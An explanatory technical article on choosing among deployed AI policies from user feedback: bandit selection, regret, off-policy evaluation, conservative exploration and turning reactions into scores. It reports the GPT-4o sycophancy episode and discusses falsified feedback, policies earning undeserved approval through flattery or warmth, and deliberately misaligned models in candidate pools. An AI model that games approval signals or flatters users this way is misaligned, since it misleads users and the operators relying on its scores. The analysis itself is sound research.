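# Choosing among learned policies from deployment feedback, and how that feedback can be manipulated

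## What it means to choose among policies after deployment

An AI system can be deployed with several trained versions and switch between them based on how people react to its answers. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers throughout, a company runs a staff assistant that has three versions. Concise keeps answers short, Detailed explains its steps, and Friendly prioritizes warmth. Drafting requests, such as emails and memos, make up 70% of the total, and code requests make up the other 30%. The table gives the share of requests on which each version succeeds, according to a trusted and careful check.

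| Policy | Drafting (70%) | Code (30%) | All requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise (the default) | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Detailed | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Friendly | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last column is a weighted average. For Concise, it is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. The company never sees this table, because checking every answer that carefully would cost too much. Instead, it has a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, edited drafts and complaints. For each new request, it has to use the reactions so far to decide which of the three should answer.

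Each of the three is a *policy*, a trained system's rule for what to do or answer in each situation. They are also the *candidates*, the policies that the system may put to use. Concise is the *default*, the candidate in use at the start and whenever the feedback gives no good reason to leave it. The *selector* is the procedure that decides which candidate handles the next request. It may know something about the request before choosing, such as its topic or its user, and that knowledge is the *context*. *Feedback* means any reaction from users or operators that the system records, including an employee rewriting a draft or giving up on the assistant altogether. The *score* is the number computed from feedback that the selector tries to raise; most of the technical literature calls it reward. *Quality* is what the score ought to stand for, as the trusted check would measure it, so the table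 shows quality. (The literature also uses "policy" for the selector's own rule for matching choices to contexts, as Slivkins does in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a standard textbook. Here the word always means one of the candidates.)

A developer might keep several policies instead of shipping only the best one because users differ, and because the best policy can depend on conditions that nobody knows in advance. On the first point, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". On the second, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear example from simulated control tasks, in which researchers trained a pool of policies on the same stored data, some bold about situations the data did not cover and some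 cautious. The boldest policy did best when the researchers changed the task, and the most cautious did best when they left it unchanged. The same reversal appeared in four further controlled settings.

### Feedback on the chosen policy only

Suppose Concise answers a request and the employee approves. The log now has one more data point about Concise, but it doesn't show whether Detailed or Friendly would have done better. Feedback on only the chosen candidate is called *bandit feedback*, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently.

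Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts an investor with a doctor. The investor sees the next day's price of every stock, including those he did not buy, so he can work out how any other portfolio would have done. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never finds out how the others would have worked for that patient. Deployed AI is usually in the doctor's position. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), which studies routing queries among several language models, explains that a deployed system typically calls only one model per query, so it sees only that model's result. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) contrasts this with counterfactual feedback, which evaluates each candidate on the history it would have produced had it been in use throughout. Counterfactual feedback requires a simulator or some other separate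 evaluator, and most operators lack a good one.

Whether the company could run all three policies on every request depends on the kind of feedback it gets. *Clipper* (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that serves predictions from several deployed models and, in one mode, queries them all. This works because the feedback is the correct answer, such as the right label for a picture, so the system can check every model's output against it. A thumbs-up on a Concise draft, however, applies only to that draft. The company could show employees all three drafts and ask which they prefer, but they would have three times as much to read.

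Even the chosen policy often gets no feedback. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) models this by limiting how much feedback the selector can request, so the selector must also choose which past answers someone should judge.

Bandit feedback forces *exploration*, which means using a candidate in order to learn about it. Exploitation means using the candidate that looks best on the evidence so far. A selector cannot just exploit, because it may permanently exclude the best policy. Suppose it tries each policy once and from then on always uses the one with the highest average. Concise fails its single trial with probability 29%, and at least one of the other two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.32 × 0.40, or about 87%. When both things happen, Concise's average stays at zero while the successful rival's average always remains above zero, so the selector never uses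 Concise again. In about a quarter of all runs (0.29 × 0.872), the selector therefore excludes the best policy for good after three requests.

More trials make it easier to identify the best policy, but they also mean using worse policies more often. Trying each policy 50 times yields only about 7 fewer successes than using Concise throughout, since Detailed does 3 percentage points worse and Friendly 11 points worse. Even so, if the requests are independent of each other, Detailed will still be ahead of Concise after those 50 trials about one time in three, and Friendly will be ahead about one time in ten. The closer two policies' success rates are, the more trials it takes to tell which is better. Algorithms such as UCB are mainly designed to decide how to divide trials among policies, and UCB favours those that might still turn out to be good.

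### Regret

The usual measure of a selector's performance is *regret*: the total score lost compared with always using the best single candidate. Write $\mu(a)$ for the average score of candidate $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these averages, and $a_t$ for the candidate that handles request number $t$. Over $T$ requests, Slivkins defines regret as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

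We assume for now that the score equals quality, so a success counts 1 and a failure 0. Concise is best, with $\mu^* = 0.71$. If the selector gives 1,000 requests to Friendly instead, the regret is 0.71 × 1,000 − 0.60 × 1,000 = 110 successes. This is an average loss, since Friendly would have 600 successes, give or take about 15, in any particular thousand requests. If the same thousand went to Detailed, the regret would be only 30 successes.

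A candidate's *gap* is the best average minus its own average, here 0.03 for Detailed and 0.11 for Friendly. To get the regret, multiply each candidate's gap by the number of times it was used, then add the results. A month of 10,000 requests, with 9,000 sent to Concise, 800 to Detailed and 200 to Friendly, has a regret of 24 + 22 = 46.

The company cannot compute its own regret, because it does not know the true averages, but regret is useful for proving guarantees about selectors and comparing them in simulation. A selector can also perform better than one with zero regret. If a selector recognised the topic and sent drafting to Concise and code to Detailed, it would succeed on 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 75% = 78.5% of requests, or 75 more per thousand than Concise alone. Yet the formula gives this selector a regret of 9 per thousand requests (300 code requests times Detailed's gap of 0.03) and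 Concise alone a regret of zero, because it counts every use of a candidate at that candidate's overall average. Work on selectors that use context therefore takes the averages separately for each context and compares the selector with the best choice in each.

### Retraining and A/B tests

Companies also use feedback in two other ways that are easy to confuse with selection, and a failure at OpenAI involved both. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

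OpenAI first retrained the model using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Retraining on feedback makes a new policy whose behaviour is unknown until somebody tests it, whereas selection changes only which candidate policy answers and leaves every candidate's weights the same.

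Then OpenAI ran an A/B test. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) describes such a test as one that splits traffic evenly and at random between the old version and the new, runs until the sample is large enough, and ends with one decision. The small group of users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the new version.

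A selector keeps choosing among policies as results arrive. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) explains that a bandit experiment can adjust its assignments after each batch of results, and that an A/B test is the case in which one batch contains all the observations. In the running example, an even three-way test on 3,000 requests would produce 30 fewer successes on Detailed and 110 fewer on Friendly than on Concise before anyone acted on the results. A selector could reduce Friendly's share as soon as its poor record showed. The test would also rank Detailed above Concise about 7% of the time, and no later results would correct the error. Even a correct result could become outdated. If code grew from 30% to more than 37.5% of requests, Detailed would become the best single policy, but a finished test would not detect the change.

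Still, some of the complaints about A/B tests go too far. Crankshaw and colleagues write that the data these tests need grows exponentially with the number of candidates, which looks wrong for a plain even split. In Seldin's bound, the risk that some candidate's average is misleading grows only in proportion to the number of candidates and shrinks exponentially with the number of trials each one gets. Adding a fourth policy therefore requires a fourth group and slightly larger groups. Fixed groups also make the statistics easier. Slivkins points out that when earlier results determine how often the selector tries a policy, the usual error bounds no longer apply directly and need a more careful argument.

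### What selection can and cannot do

The clearest advantage of selection is that it is easy to undo. OpenAI's rollback to an earlier model took around 24 hours. A selector that keeps all its candidates running can return to the default at the next request, though the company pays to keep them running. To test how a selector handles a broken model, Crankshaw and colleagues sent 20,000 image queries to five models, sabotaging the best one after 5,000 queries and repairing it after 10,000. The selector moved traffic to the other models soon after the fault appeared and gradually moved it back after the repair, without human intervention. These conditions were close to a best case, since the fault was severe and the selector learned the correct answer immediately after each query. If users only occasionally give a thumbs up or down and the gap between models is 3 points, the selector can still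 switch instantly, but it may need thousands of requests to gather enough evidence to do so.

The other advantage is that the operator can examine every option before any user meets it. *OrcaRouter* (2026), which routes requests among language models, changes its pool of models only between deployment intervals, so the operator can run these checks then. But vetting finds only the problems the operator tests for. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's reviews, which included no specific test for flattery, and it could have entered a pool of candidates the same way.

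Selection cannot do better than the best use of its candidates. The staff assistant can reach at most 71% using one policy for all requests, and at most 78.5% choosing by topic alone. If all three policies fail at some kind of request, choosing among them won't help. Exceeding that limit requires a new or improved candidate. In the control-task study of bold and cautious policies, the selector picks a policy for the current situation at each step, and training then updates that policy. This can raise the limit, but the policies in use soon differ from the ones that were vetted.

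### When the score parts from quality

In practice, a policy's score can differ from its quality, although we have treated them as the same number so far. They can differ in two ways that matter a great deal for a selector, because it acts on the score automatically.

An outsider, or a department that favours one policy, could falsify the feedback. If they turned one in twenty of Concise's recorded successes into failures, its score would drop from 71% to 67.5%, and Detailed, at 68%, would take the lead. Because the true gap is so small, a mistaken switch would lower the success rate only slightly, but it is also easy to cause.

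The other is that a policy earns approval it does not deserve, even though the reactions are genuine and nobody has altered the log. Suppose employees approve every real success, but also approve three in ten of Friendly's failures because it is warm. Friendly's score is then 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72%, the highest of the three. A selector that always used Friendly would have no regret as measured by the score, but would produce 110 fewer real successes per thousand requests than one that always used the best policy. The GPT-4o episode was a failure of this kind, and OpenAI said that users' approval was part of its reason for launching.

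An operator building such a system faces the tasks in roughly this order. Before launch, the operator uses past data to pick candidate policies and a default, and writes a rule for turning reactions into a score. The operator then needs an algorithm for switching among the policies. The first version treats all requests alike, and later versions take account of context, then of changed conditions and candidates that are still learning. After that, the operator has to ask how outsiders could steer the choice, how a policy could win undeserved approval, which selection algorithms tolerate some false feedback, and what checks to put around whichever algorithm is in use. The last question is how much of this anyone has shown to work outside a simulation.

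## Picking the candidates and the default from past data

A company about to launch an assistant usually has more trained policies than it can sensibly deploy, because changing the random seed, training method, objective or even a single setting produces another policy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, made five candidates for each of their simulated control tasks by varying how heavily training penalised actions that the stored data did not cover. A light penalty can produce a policy that seeks reward through actions a human supervisor would call dangerous, while a heavy one can make the policy overcautious and mediocre. Nobody knew before deployment which of the five would do best.

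### A small, varied set

Every extra candidate uses up trials. For the selection algorithm that Li and colleagues use, the worst-case bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so going from 5 candidates to 20 doubles it. They conclude that operators should shorten the list if they have enough prior knowledge to do so. Near-duplicates are less harmful than the bound suggests, since choosing one over the other adds almost no regret, but they still use trials that could have helped distinguish policies that really differ.

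Variety matters because different policies win on different requests. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* cites a comparison of six language models in which the best one won only 32% of the time. In the running example, if the company included two copies of Concise instead of Concise and Detailed, it would lose everything Detailed adds on code. Friendly isn't the best policy on either topic, so the company could drop it without losing anything, but it can't know that before launch.

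Adding more varied candidates stops helping at some point. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for picking four language models to work as a team. Some methods found better teams when the pool grew from 8 models to 16. At 32, several gained nothing further or did worse, apparently because the larger pool included weak models that stood out mainly for their unusual mistakes. A selector that gives each request to one policy differs from a team of four, but an operator who adds candidates only because they look different runs the same risk.

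### Screening candidates by what they do

Cao and colleagues also tested whether these methods would keep harmful models out. They put between one and six deliberately misaligned models into a pool of ten, gave them innocuous one-line descriptions like those of the other models, and had each method pick four. They repeated this ten times, varying the order in which they added and removed models. With six misaligned models in the pool, random picking gives a team that is 40% aligned on average.

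Choosing by description did about as well as chance. Some methods based on observed behaviour did better. In the best one, another language model interviewed each candidate over four turns about reasoning, code, facts, honesty and open conversation, then rated the transcripts side by side.

The result for descriptions is unsurprising, because a supplier can write whatever it likes. The result for behaviour needs a caveat, because one of the better methods discarded the less able half of the pool before choosing, which catches a misaligned model only if it also performs worse. In the pool of 32, the team chosen by the interview method solved 34% of a set of school maths problems when a router divided them among its members. Random teams averaged 50%, and a team of the four models with the best individual scores reached 79%. Interviews therefore seem more useful for rejecting candidates than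 for ranking the ones that remain.

### Estimating a candidate from somebody else's log

To rank the policies, the company must estimate how each would do in use. A policy's own prediction of its value is a poor guide (picking the policy with the highest prediction did badly on two of the three robot-walking tasks that Li and colleagues tried). A log from an earlier system is better, if the company can correct for how that system chose who answered what. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would have done from data that another policy or selector produced.

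Suppose the company ran a pilot in which a random draw gave each request to Concise with probability 0.8 and to Detailed and Friendly with probability 0.1 each. Suppose too that the log holds true successes and failures. The probability with which the selector chose the candidate it used is the *propensity*. Write $r_t$ for the result of request $t$ (1 or 0), $a_t$ for the candidate that answered it and $p_t$ for the propensity. The inverse-propensity estimate for candidate $a$ over $n$ requests is

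$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}}{p_t}\, r_t$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}$ is 1 when candidate $a$ answered and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts only the requests that $a$ answered. Dividing by the propensity weights each of those results to also represent similar requests that other candidates answered. In a pilot of 1,000 requests, about 100 go to Detailed and about 68 of those succeed. Each success counts ten times, which gives 680 out of 1,000, or 0.68.

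This estimate is correct on average, but the result of any single pilot can be far off. The standard error is about 0.08, compared with 0.015 if Detailed had answered all 1,000 requests. The error is larger partly because there are only 100 results, and partly because the number of requests that reach Detailed varies by chance. If 110 requests reach it instead of 100, the estimate rises by 10% even though Detailed is no better.

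A plain average of Detailed's 100 results avoids this second problem and has a standard error of about 0.05, but it works only because the draw ignored the topic. Suppose the pilot had sent Detailed 4% of drafting requests and 24% of code requests, which is still 10% overall. Most of Detailed's requests would then be code, where it is strong, and its plain average would be about 72%, higher than the 71% that Concise achieves on the full mix. The weighted formula multiplies each drafting success by 25 and each code success by about 4, so its estimate is still 68% on average, with a standard error of about 0.11.

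Weighting cannot make up for a kind of request that a candidate never received. If the pilot had given Detailed no drafting requests, the formula would return about 0.225, the contribution of code alone. The formula also fails if nobody recorded the propensities.

A policy that took no part in the pilot needs a different weight. For each logged answer, the company divides the new policy's probability of giving that answer by the old policy's. This weight is manageable when the policy makes one choice from a short list. Over an episode, meaning one complete run of a task with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy was 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, then after 50 steps the weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. At 0.8 per step it is about 0.00001. An average over thousands of episodes can then depend on a handful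 of them. A language model's reply is also an episode, because the model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at each step. A reply of 50 tokens is a short paragraph.

### Better estimates and cautious ones

One remedy is to combine the weights with a prediction. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model $\hat q(x_t, a)$ that predicts how candidate $a$ would do on request $x_t$, then uses the weighted results only to correct the model's errors:

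$$\hat V_{DR}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_t,a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}}{p_t}\bigl(r_t - \hat q(x_t,a)\bigr)\right]$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is centred on the truth if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. If both are wrong, there is no such guarantee. With accurate predictions for each topic, the standard error for Detailed in the original pilot falls from 0.08 to about 0.046. A model that predicts 90% for everything still leaves the estimate centred on 68%, with a standard error of about 0.05.

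An operator deciding whether to replace a working default may care less about the best guess of a new policy's score than about how bad the policy could be. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower bound on a policy's average score from logged data, at a confidence level the operator picks. The main obstacle is very large weights. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound, uses only the range of the weighted results, here 0 to 10, and at 95% confidence it guarantees just 29% for Detailed. Thomas and colleagues cap the rare huge values, which makes the bound much tighter. The bound remains valid because capping can only lower the estimate. The usual normal approximation would give about 55% here, but without a strict guarantee.

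Neither figure is close to 71%, so a company that demands such a bound keeps Concise. That is the correct decision here, but the pilot provides little evidence for it. The inverse-propensity method would need a log of about 34,000 requests to reduce the standard error of the difference between Concise and Detailed to half of their 3-point gap.

### Adding a few live trials

When logged data isn't enough to choose a policy, the operator can run some candidates for real. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing which ones to run when there may be more candidates than trials. The method starts with an offline estimate of each candidate's performance. It then measures how similar the policies are by comparing the actions they take in the same stored situations. Similar policies probably perform similarly, so a result for one also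 updates the estimates for others like it. At each step, the method runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate (its current mean plus an allowance for uncertainty) and updates all the estimates. When no trials remain, it recommends the policy with the highest mean.

They tested this on 16 simulated tasks, covering robot control and Atari games, with 50 or 200 candidates at a time. Their method soon did better than taking the policy with the best offline estimate. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, it took under 100 episodes to find a policy with less than half the shortfall of that one. At every budget they considered, testing candidates evenly without offline estimates did worse than relying on the estimates and running no tests. The results of even testing also got much worse as the pool grew from 25 policies to 200, while their method was almost unaffected because the extra policies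 mostly resembled ones already there.

On a real robot arm that stacks objects, the offline estimates were already very good, but the method improved on them in fewer than 200 evaluations, though results varied a lot between runs. Konyushkova and colleagues also used it to choose 5 of 69 checkpoints from one policy's training, and all five beat the previous best by 1.55% to 4.95%.

The offline estimates helped only when they were reasonably good. On some tasks, importance sampling, which includes inverse-propensity weighting, had such large errors that it tended to rank good policies below bad ones. With a budget of 50 episodes, starting from such estimates could be worse than having no estimates at all. Konyushkova and colleagues recommend fitted Q-evaluation, which learns from the stored data to predict a policy's total future score without multiplying ratios.

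Their measure of success also leaves out harm done during the trials. It counts only how far the final recommendation falls short of the best candidate, so a terrible episode uses one unit of budget and carries no other penalty. They assume that safety controls on the hardware stop anything dangerous. The staff assistant's trials would involve employees with work to do, so each bad answer would be a loss even if the final recommendation were good.

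### Past experience as a head start

The company has to decide how much its pre-launch evidence should count once live results arrive. A convenient way is to treat its starting belief, or *prior*, as a number of made-up trials, called pseudo-observations. Konyushkova and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which divides the variance of one live result by the variance of the offline estimate to get the number of live episodes the estimate counts as. For Detailed, a pilot of 1,000 requests counts as about 34 live trials (0.218 / 0.0063) under plain inverse-propensity weighting, and about 100 with a doubly robust estimate and accurate predictions. In the 34-trial case, the company could enter Detailed as having 23 successes and 11 failures, then add real results as they come.

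An overconfident prior is one that counts for more trials than the evidence deserves. For example, enthusiastic testers in a demonstration might give Friendly a 90% success rate, which the company then enters as 1,000 trials. If a selector always uses the candidate with the highest average and has Concise's average set correctly at 71%, it would use Friendly for about 1,730 requests before Friendly's average dropped below 71%, and would lose 190 successes. If the company entered the same 90% as 34 trials, the selector would use Friendly for about 59 requests and lose six or seven successes. The expected loss is the number of trials the prior counts for, multiplied by the gap between the prior's success rate and the best candidate's average.

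A prior that is too low can do more lasting harm than one that is too high. A candidate rated too high gets used, and the results provide evidence to correct its rating. But if the company started Concise at 60% and had Detailed in use at 68%, this selector would permanently exclude Concise, as can also happen after an unlucky first trial. This is a reason to keep priors weak and continue some exploration, even for candidates that did badly in past data.

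Pseudo-observations use past experience as evidence about each candidate, but it is sometimes more useful as evidence about the situation. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) considers tasks too short to try every policy. In its example, a robot golfer has four clubs, three shots and no way to measure the distance to the hole. It has records of how each club performed on four practice holes, at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. After a shot, it can judge only roughly where the ball stopped, but that is enough to suggest which practice hole this one resembles, and so which club to use next.

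Formally, the agent keeps a belief $\beta(\tau)$, the probability that the new task is of remembered type $\tau$. After using policy $\pi_t$ and observing signal $\sigma_t$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_t(\tau) \propto P(\sigma_t \mid \tau, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)$$

Suppose the company has served office teams, which have the usual mix of requests, and development teams, which have the reverse (30% drafting, 70% code). On a development team's requests, Concise succeeds 59% of the time and Detailed 72%. When a new team joins, the selector gives each kind a 50% probability. Concise then answers ten requests, and only four succeed. That result is 3.8 times as likely with a development team as with an office team, so the probability that this is a development team rises to 79%. Concise's expected success rate for this team is now about 61% and Detailed's about 71%, so the selector can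 switch to Detailed before trying it with them.

This speed depends on the memories being relevant. Someone has to run every policy on labelled examples of every type beforehand, and a new team may not resemble any of those types. If a sales team did best with Friendly, the update would still divide all the probability between office and development, and Friendly is not the best choice for either. A selector that goes by expected scores would then never pick it. Rosman and colleagues therefore add exploration, for instance by choosing a policy at random a small fraction of the time.

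### Exploring without falling far below the default

All of these methods can still send many requests to a bad newcomer. *Conservative bandits* put a limit on this. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to find a better web page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. If $\mu_0$ is the default's average score and $\alpha$ the share that the operator is willing to lose, the rule is that after every request $t$,

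$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is a budget for exploration. With Concise as the default and a 5% allowance, each use of Concise adds 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.0355 to the budget. A newcomer the company knows nothing about might fail every time, so the company has to assume that each use of it subtracts 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.6745. It takes nineteen uses of Concise to offset one use of the newcomer, so the newcomer gets about one request in twenty.

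The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the candidate that ordinary UCB would choose. It then computes a pessimistic value for the budget, assuming that every candidate tried so far is only as good as the lower end of its confidence interval. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the candidate gets the request; otherwise, the default does. Good results raise a newcomer's lower bound, which reduces how much both its past and future uses count against the budget. Once the bound passes 0.6745, using the newcomer no longer draws on the budget.

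Getting there can take a while. With Wu and colleagues' simplest confidence formula and a 5% chance of error, Detailed's lower bound would stay at zero for about its first 70 uses. If one request in twenty goes to exploration, that takes about 1,400 requests, or more if Friendly is explored too. Tighter formulas shorten this. Still, their method is much better than using only the default until the budget could cover any plausible loss. That approach multiplies the worst-case regret, whereas Conservative UCB adds a separate term to it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In simulations with a 10% allowance and a default slightly worse than the best candidate, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of unrestricted UCB.

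*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to selectors that use context, where the default may act differently on different requests. Since the rule above applies to average scores, bad luck can still push the actual total below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the scores actually received, for fields such as health care and investment. Tasks with many steps are harder because earlier exploration may have led to a state where the default also does badly, so returning to the default may not rebuild the budget straight away (*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

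A weak default sets a low floor. If Concise is the default, the rule adds nothing to the bound on regret, because every request it holds back goes to the best policy. If the company had picked Friendly, the rule would hold back the same requests, but each would be 11 percentage points less likely to succeed. While newcomers get one request in twenty, about 105 successes would be lost per thousand requests. The budget would not show this loss, because it measures everything against Friendly.

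Even with the right default, a wrong estimate of its average can do damage. If the company estimated Concise's average at only 60%, the floor would drop to 57%. Friendly would be above that floor and could take any number of requests, at a real loss of about 15%, three times what the company agreed to. Wu and colleagues have a version that learns the default's average from live results, with only slightly higher regret. It is the safer choice unless the default already has a long record under the same conditions.

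## Turning the reactions of users and operators into a score

The estimates so far assume every logged result is a true success or failure. In practice, the company has only people's reactions, and somebody has to write the rule that turns them into a score.

### What each reaction measures

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest signal to use because it takes little work to convert to a number. It measures whether somebody was pleased or annoyed enough to click at that moment, so it can miss problems found later, as when an employee approves a piece of code and then discovers that it doesn't work.

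Complaints that people type into the conversation are more detailed, but someone has to find and interpret them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to search real chat logs for users who rephrased their request, pointed out an error or asked for clarification. Some complaints aren't the policy's fault. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the recipe may have been fine. A second model judged that only 48% of the complaints would apply to anybody asking the same question.

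A pairwise choice avoids differences in how strict people are, because one person judges two answers to the same request. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score $s$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suppose employees pick the answer that succeeds and choose at random when both succeed or both fail. Concise then beats Detailed 51.5% of the time, a score difference of 0.06, and it takes about 4,400 comparisons for the standard error to fall to half of the 1.5-point lead over 50%. Individual choices are also noisy. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), who build chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger at Meta, had three annotators judge each pair of answers, then trained a model to predict the choices. Training raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on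 pairs where all three annotators agreed. Testing against one annotator picked at random hid this improvement, because accuracy stayed at 59%.

For a writing assistant, edits are often a better source of feedback, because people make them for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) turns edits into a cost by dividing the Levenshtein distance between the original answer and the edited version by the length of the original. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements, here counted in words, that changes one text into the other. An unedited draft has a cost of 0, and if an employee replaces 12 words of a 100-word email, deletes 5 and adds 3, the cost is 0.20.

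Misra and colleagues also used this cost to choose among policies. They trained three policies on the same log of edits, each by a different method, and a UCB algorithm selected among them over 200 requests. They tested this on summaries and on emails, with logs from users who corrected everything and from users who corrected only part. In each of the four settings, some fixed policy did better on average than the selector, but the best policy for summaries was not the best for emails. The selector's worst shortfall across the settings was 0.16. Two of the fixed policies had worst shortfalls of 0.58 and 0.87, and the third's was close to the selector's. The users were language models working from lists of preferences, so the experiment did not cover people who are too busy to edit.

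Edit distance is also an unreliable score for real edits. It treats all words alike, so reversing a condition in code may change one word while rewording a greeting changes ten. And if an employee abandons a draft and starts again in another window, the draft stays unedited and gets a perfect score.

Users also give feedback by continuing a conversation, leaving it, or switching between Concise and Detailed, but the meaning of these actions depends on the product. Nie and colleagues count a reply within ten minutes as a good sign, which makes sense for social chat. In the staff assistant, a quick reply may mean that the answer didn't work, since an employee with a working answer has no reason to write again. Switching by hand from Concise to Detailed is a clearer sign that the employee prefers Detailed, although they may have needed more explanation only for that request.

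### The price of an override

An operator who supervises a system can overrule it. Li and colleagues combine such disagreements with the ordinary measure of success on the task. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the score is

$$s = \alpha_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq a_t^{E}\}$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $a_t$ is the policy's action and $a_t^{E}$ is what the operator would have done, so the second sum counts disagreements. (For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities, small differences don't count.)

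The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine how much the two sums count relative to each other. For a simulated running robot, Li and colleagues used 1/8,500 and 1/1,000, so one disagreement lowers the score as much as losing 8.5 points of task return. The table shows the three best of their five policies, with scores recalculated from their published averages for three different penalties per disagreement.

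| Caution penalty in training | Task return | Disagreements | Score at half the price | Score at the price used | Score at triple the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,732 | 131 | **0.962** | 0.896 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 8,292 | 59 | 0.946 | **0.917** | 0.799 |
| 10 | 8,076 | 49 | 0.926 | 0.901 | **0.803** |

If the score deducts less than about 6 points of return for each disagreement, the boldest of the three policies wins, and if it deducts more than about 22, the most cautious wins. The data can't determine the right deduction, so the operator has to decide how much an interruption matters, preferably before seeing which policy benefits.

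The disagreement counts are also more reliable than counts from a human operator would be. Li and colleagues' operator is a separately trained program, which they could compare with the policy at every step. A person would override only the actions they noticed, so the count would also depend on how closely they were watching. The formula also assumes that the operator is always right, so it penalises a policy for choosing a better action than the operator's.

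### Who rates, and on what

Most people never rate anything, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose that 1% of the employees who are satisfied with Concise's answer rate it, and 4% of the dissatisfied ones do. Out of 10,000 requests, 71 of the 7,100 satisfied employees click thumbs-up and 116 of the 2,900 dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, so only 38% of the ratings are positive. Friendly ends its answers with a warm goodbye, which raises the share of satisfied employees who rate to 3%. It gets 180 thumbs-up from 6,000 satisfied employees and 160 thumbs-down from the other 4,000, so 53% of its ratings are positive. The selector therefore chooses Friendly, even though its satisfaction rate is 11 points lower and everyone rated honestly.

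Write $q$ for quality, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied people respond. Then on average

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

If $r_+/r_-$ is the same for every candidate, the ratings give the wrong satisfaction rates but still rank the candidates correctly. At Concise's response rates, for example, Detailed would score 35%, just behind Concise. A selector needs only the ranking, so a bias that all candidates share won't mislead it, but even small differences in bias between candidates can. Friendly takes the lead once more than about 1.6% of its satisfied users respond, and Detailed does once more than about 1.15% of its satisfied users respond. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only increases the selector's confidence in the wrong ranking.

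Differences in rating rates between kinds of request can have the same effect, even if happy and unhappy people respond equally often. If developers are 1.4 times as likely to rate as other staff, code reaches 37.5% of the ratings, the share at which Detailed overtakes Concise. If they are five times as likely, Detailed scores 72% and Concise 60%. If the company knows the topic of each request, it can easily correct this bias by computing each policy's average separately for drafting and code, then weighting the two by their shares of all requests. This restores the scores to 68% for Detailed and 71% for Concise.

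### Why Meta's team didn't optimise user signals directly

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions to an answer: a reply within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for replies and thumbs-up largely agreed with their preference model, built from annotators' choices. They still judged the user signals unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, because a model could raise its reward by exploiting biases in the signals, four of which they list.

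- People often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. Predicted approval therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so flattery gets the credit.
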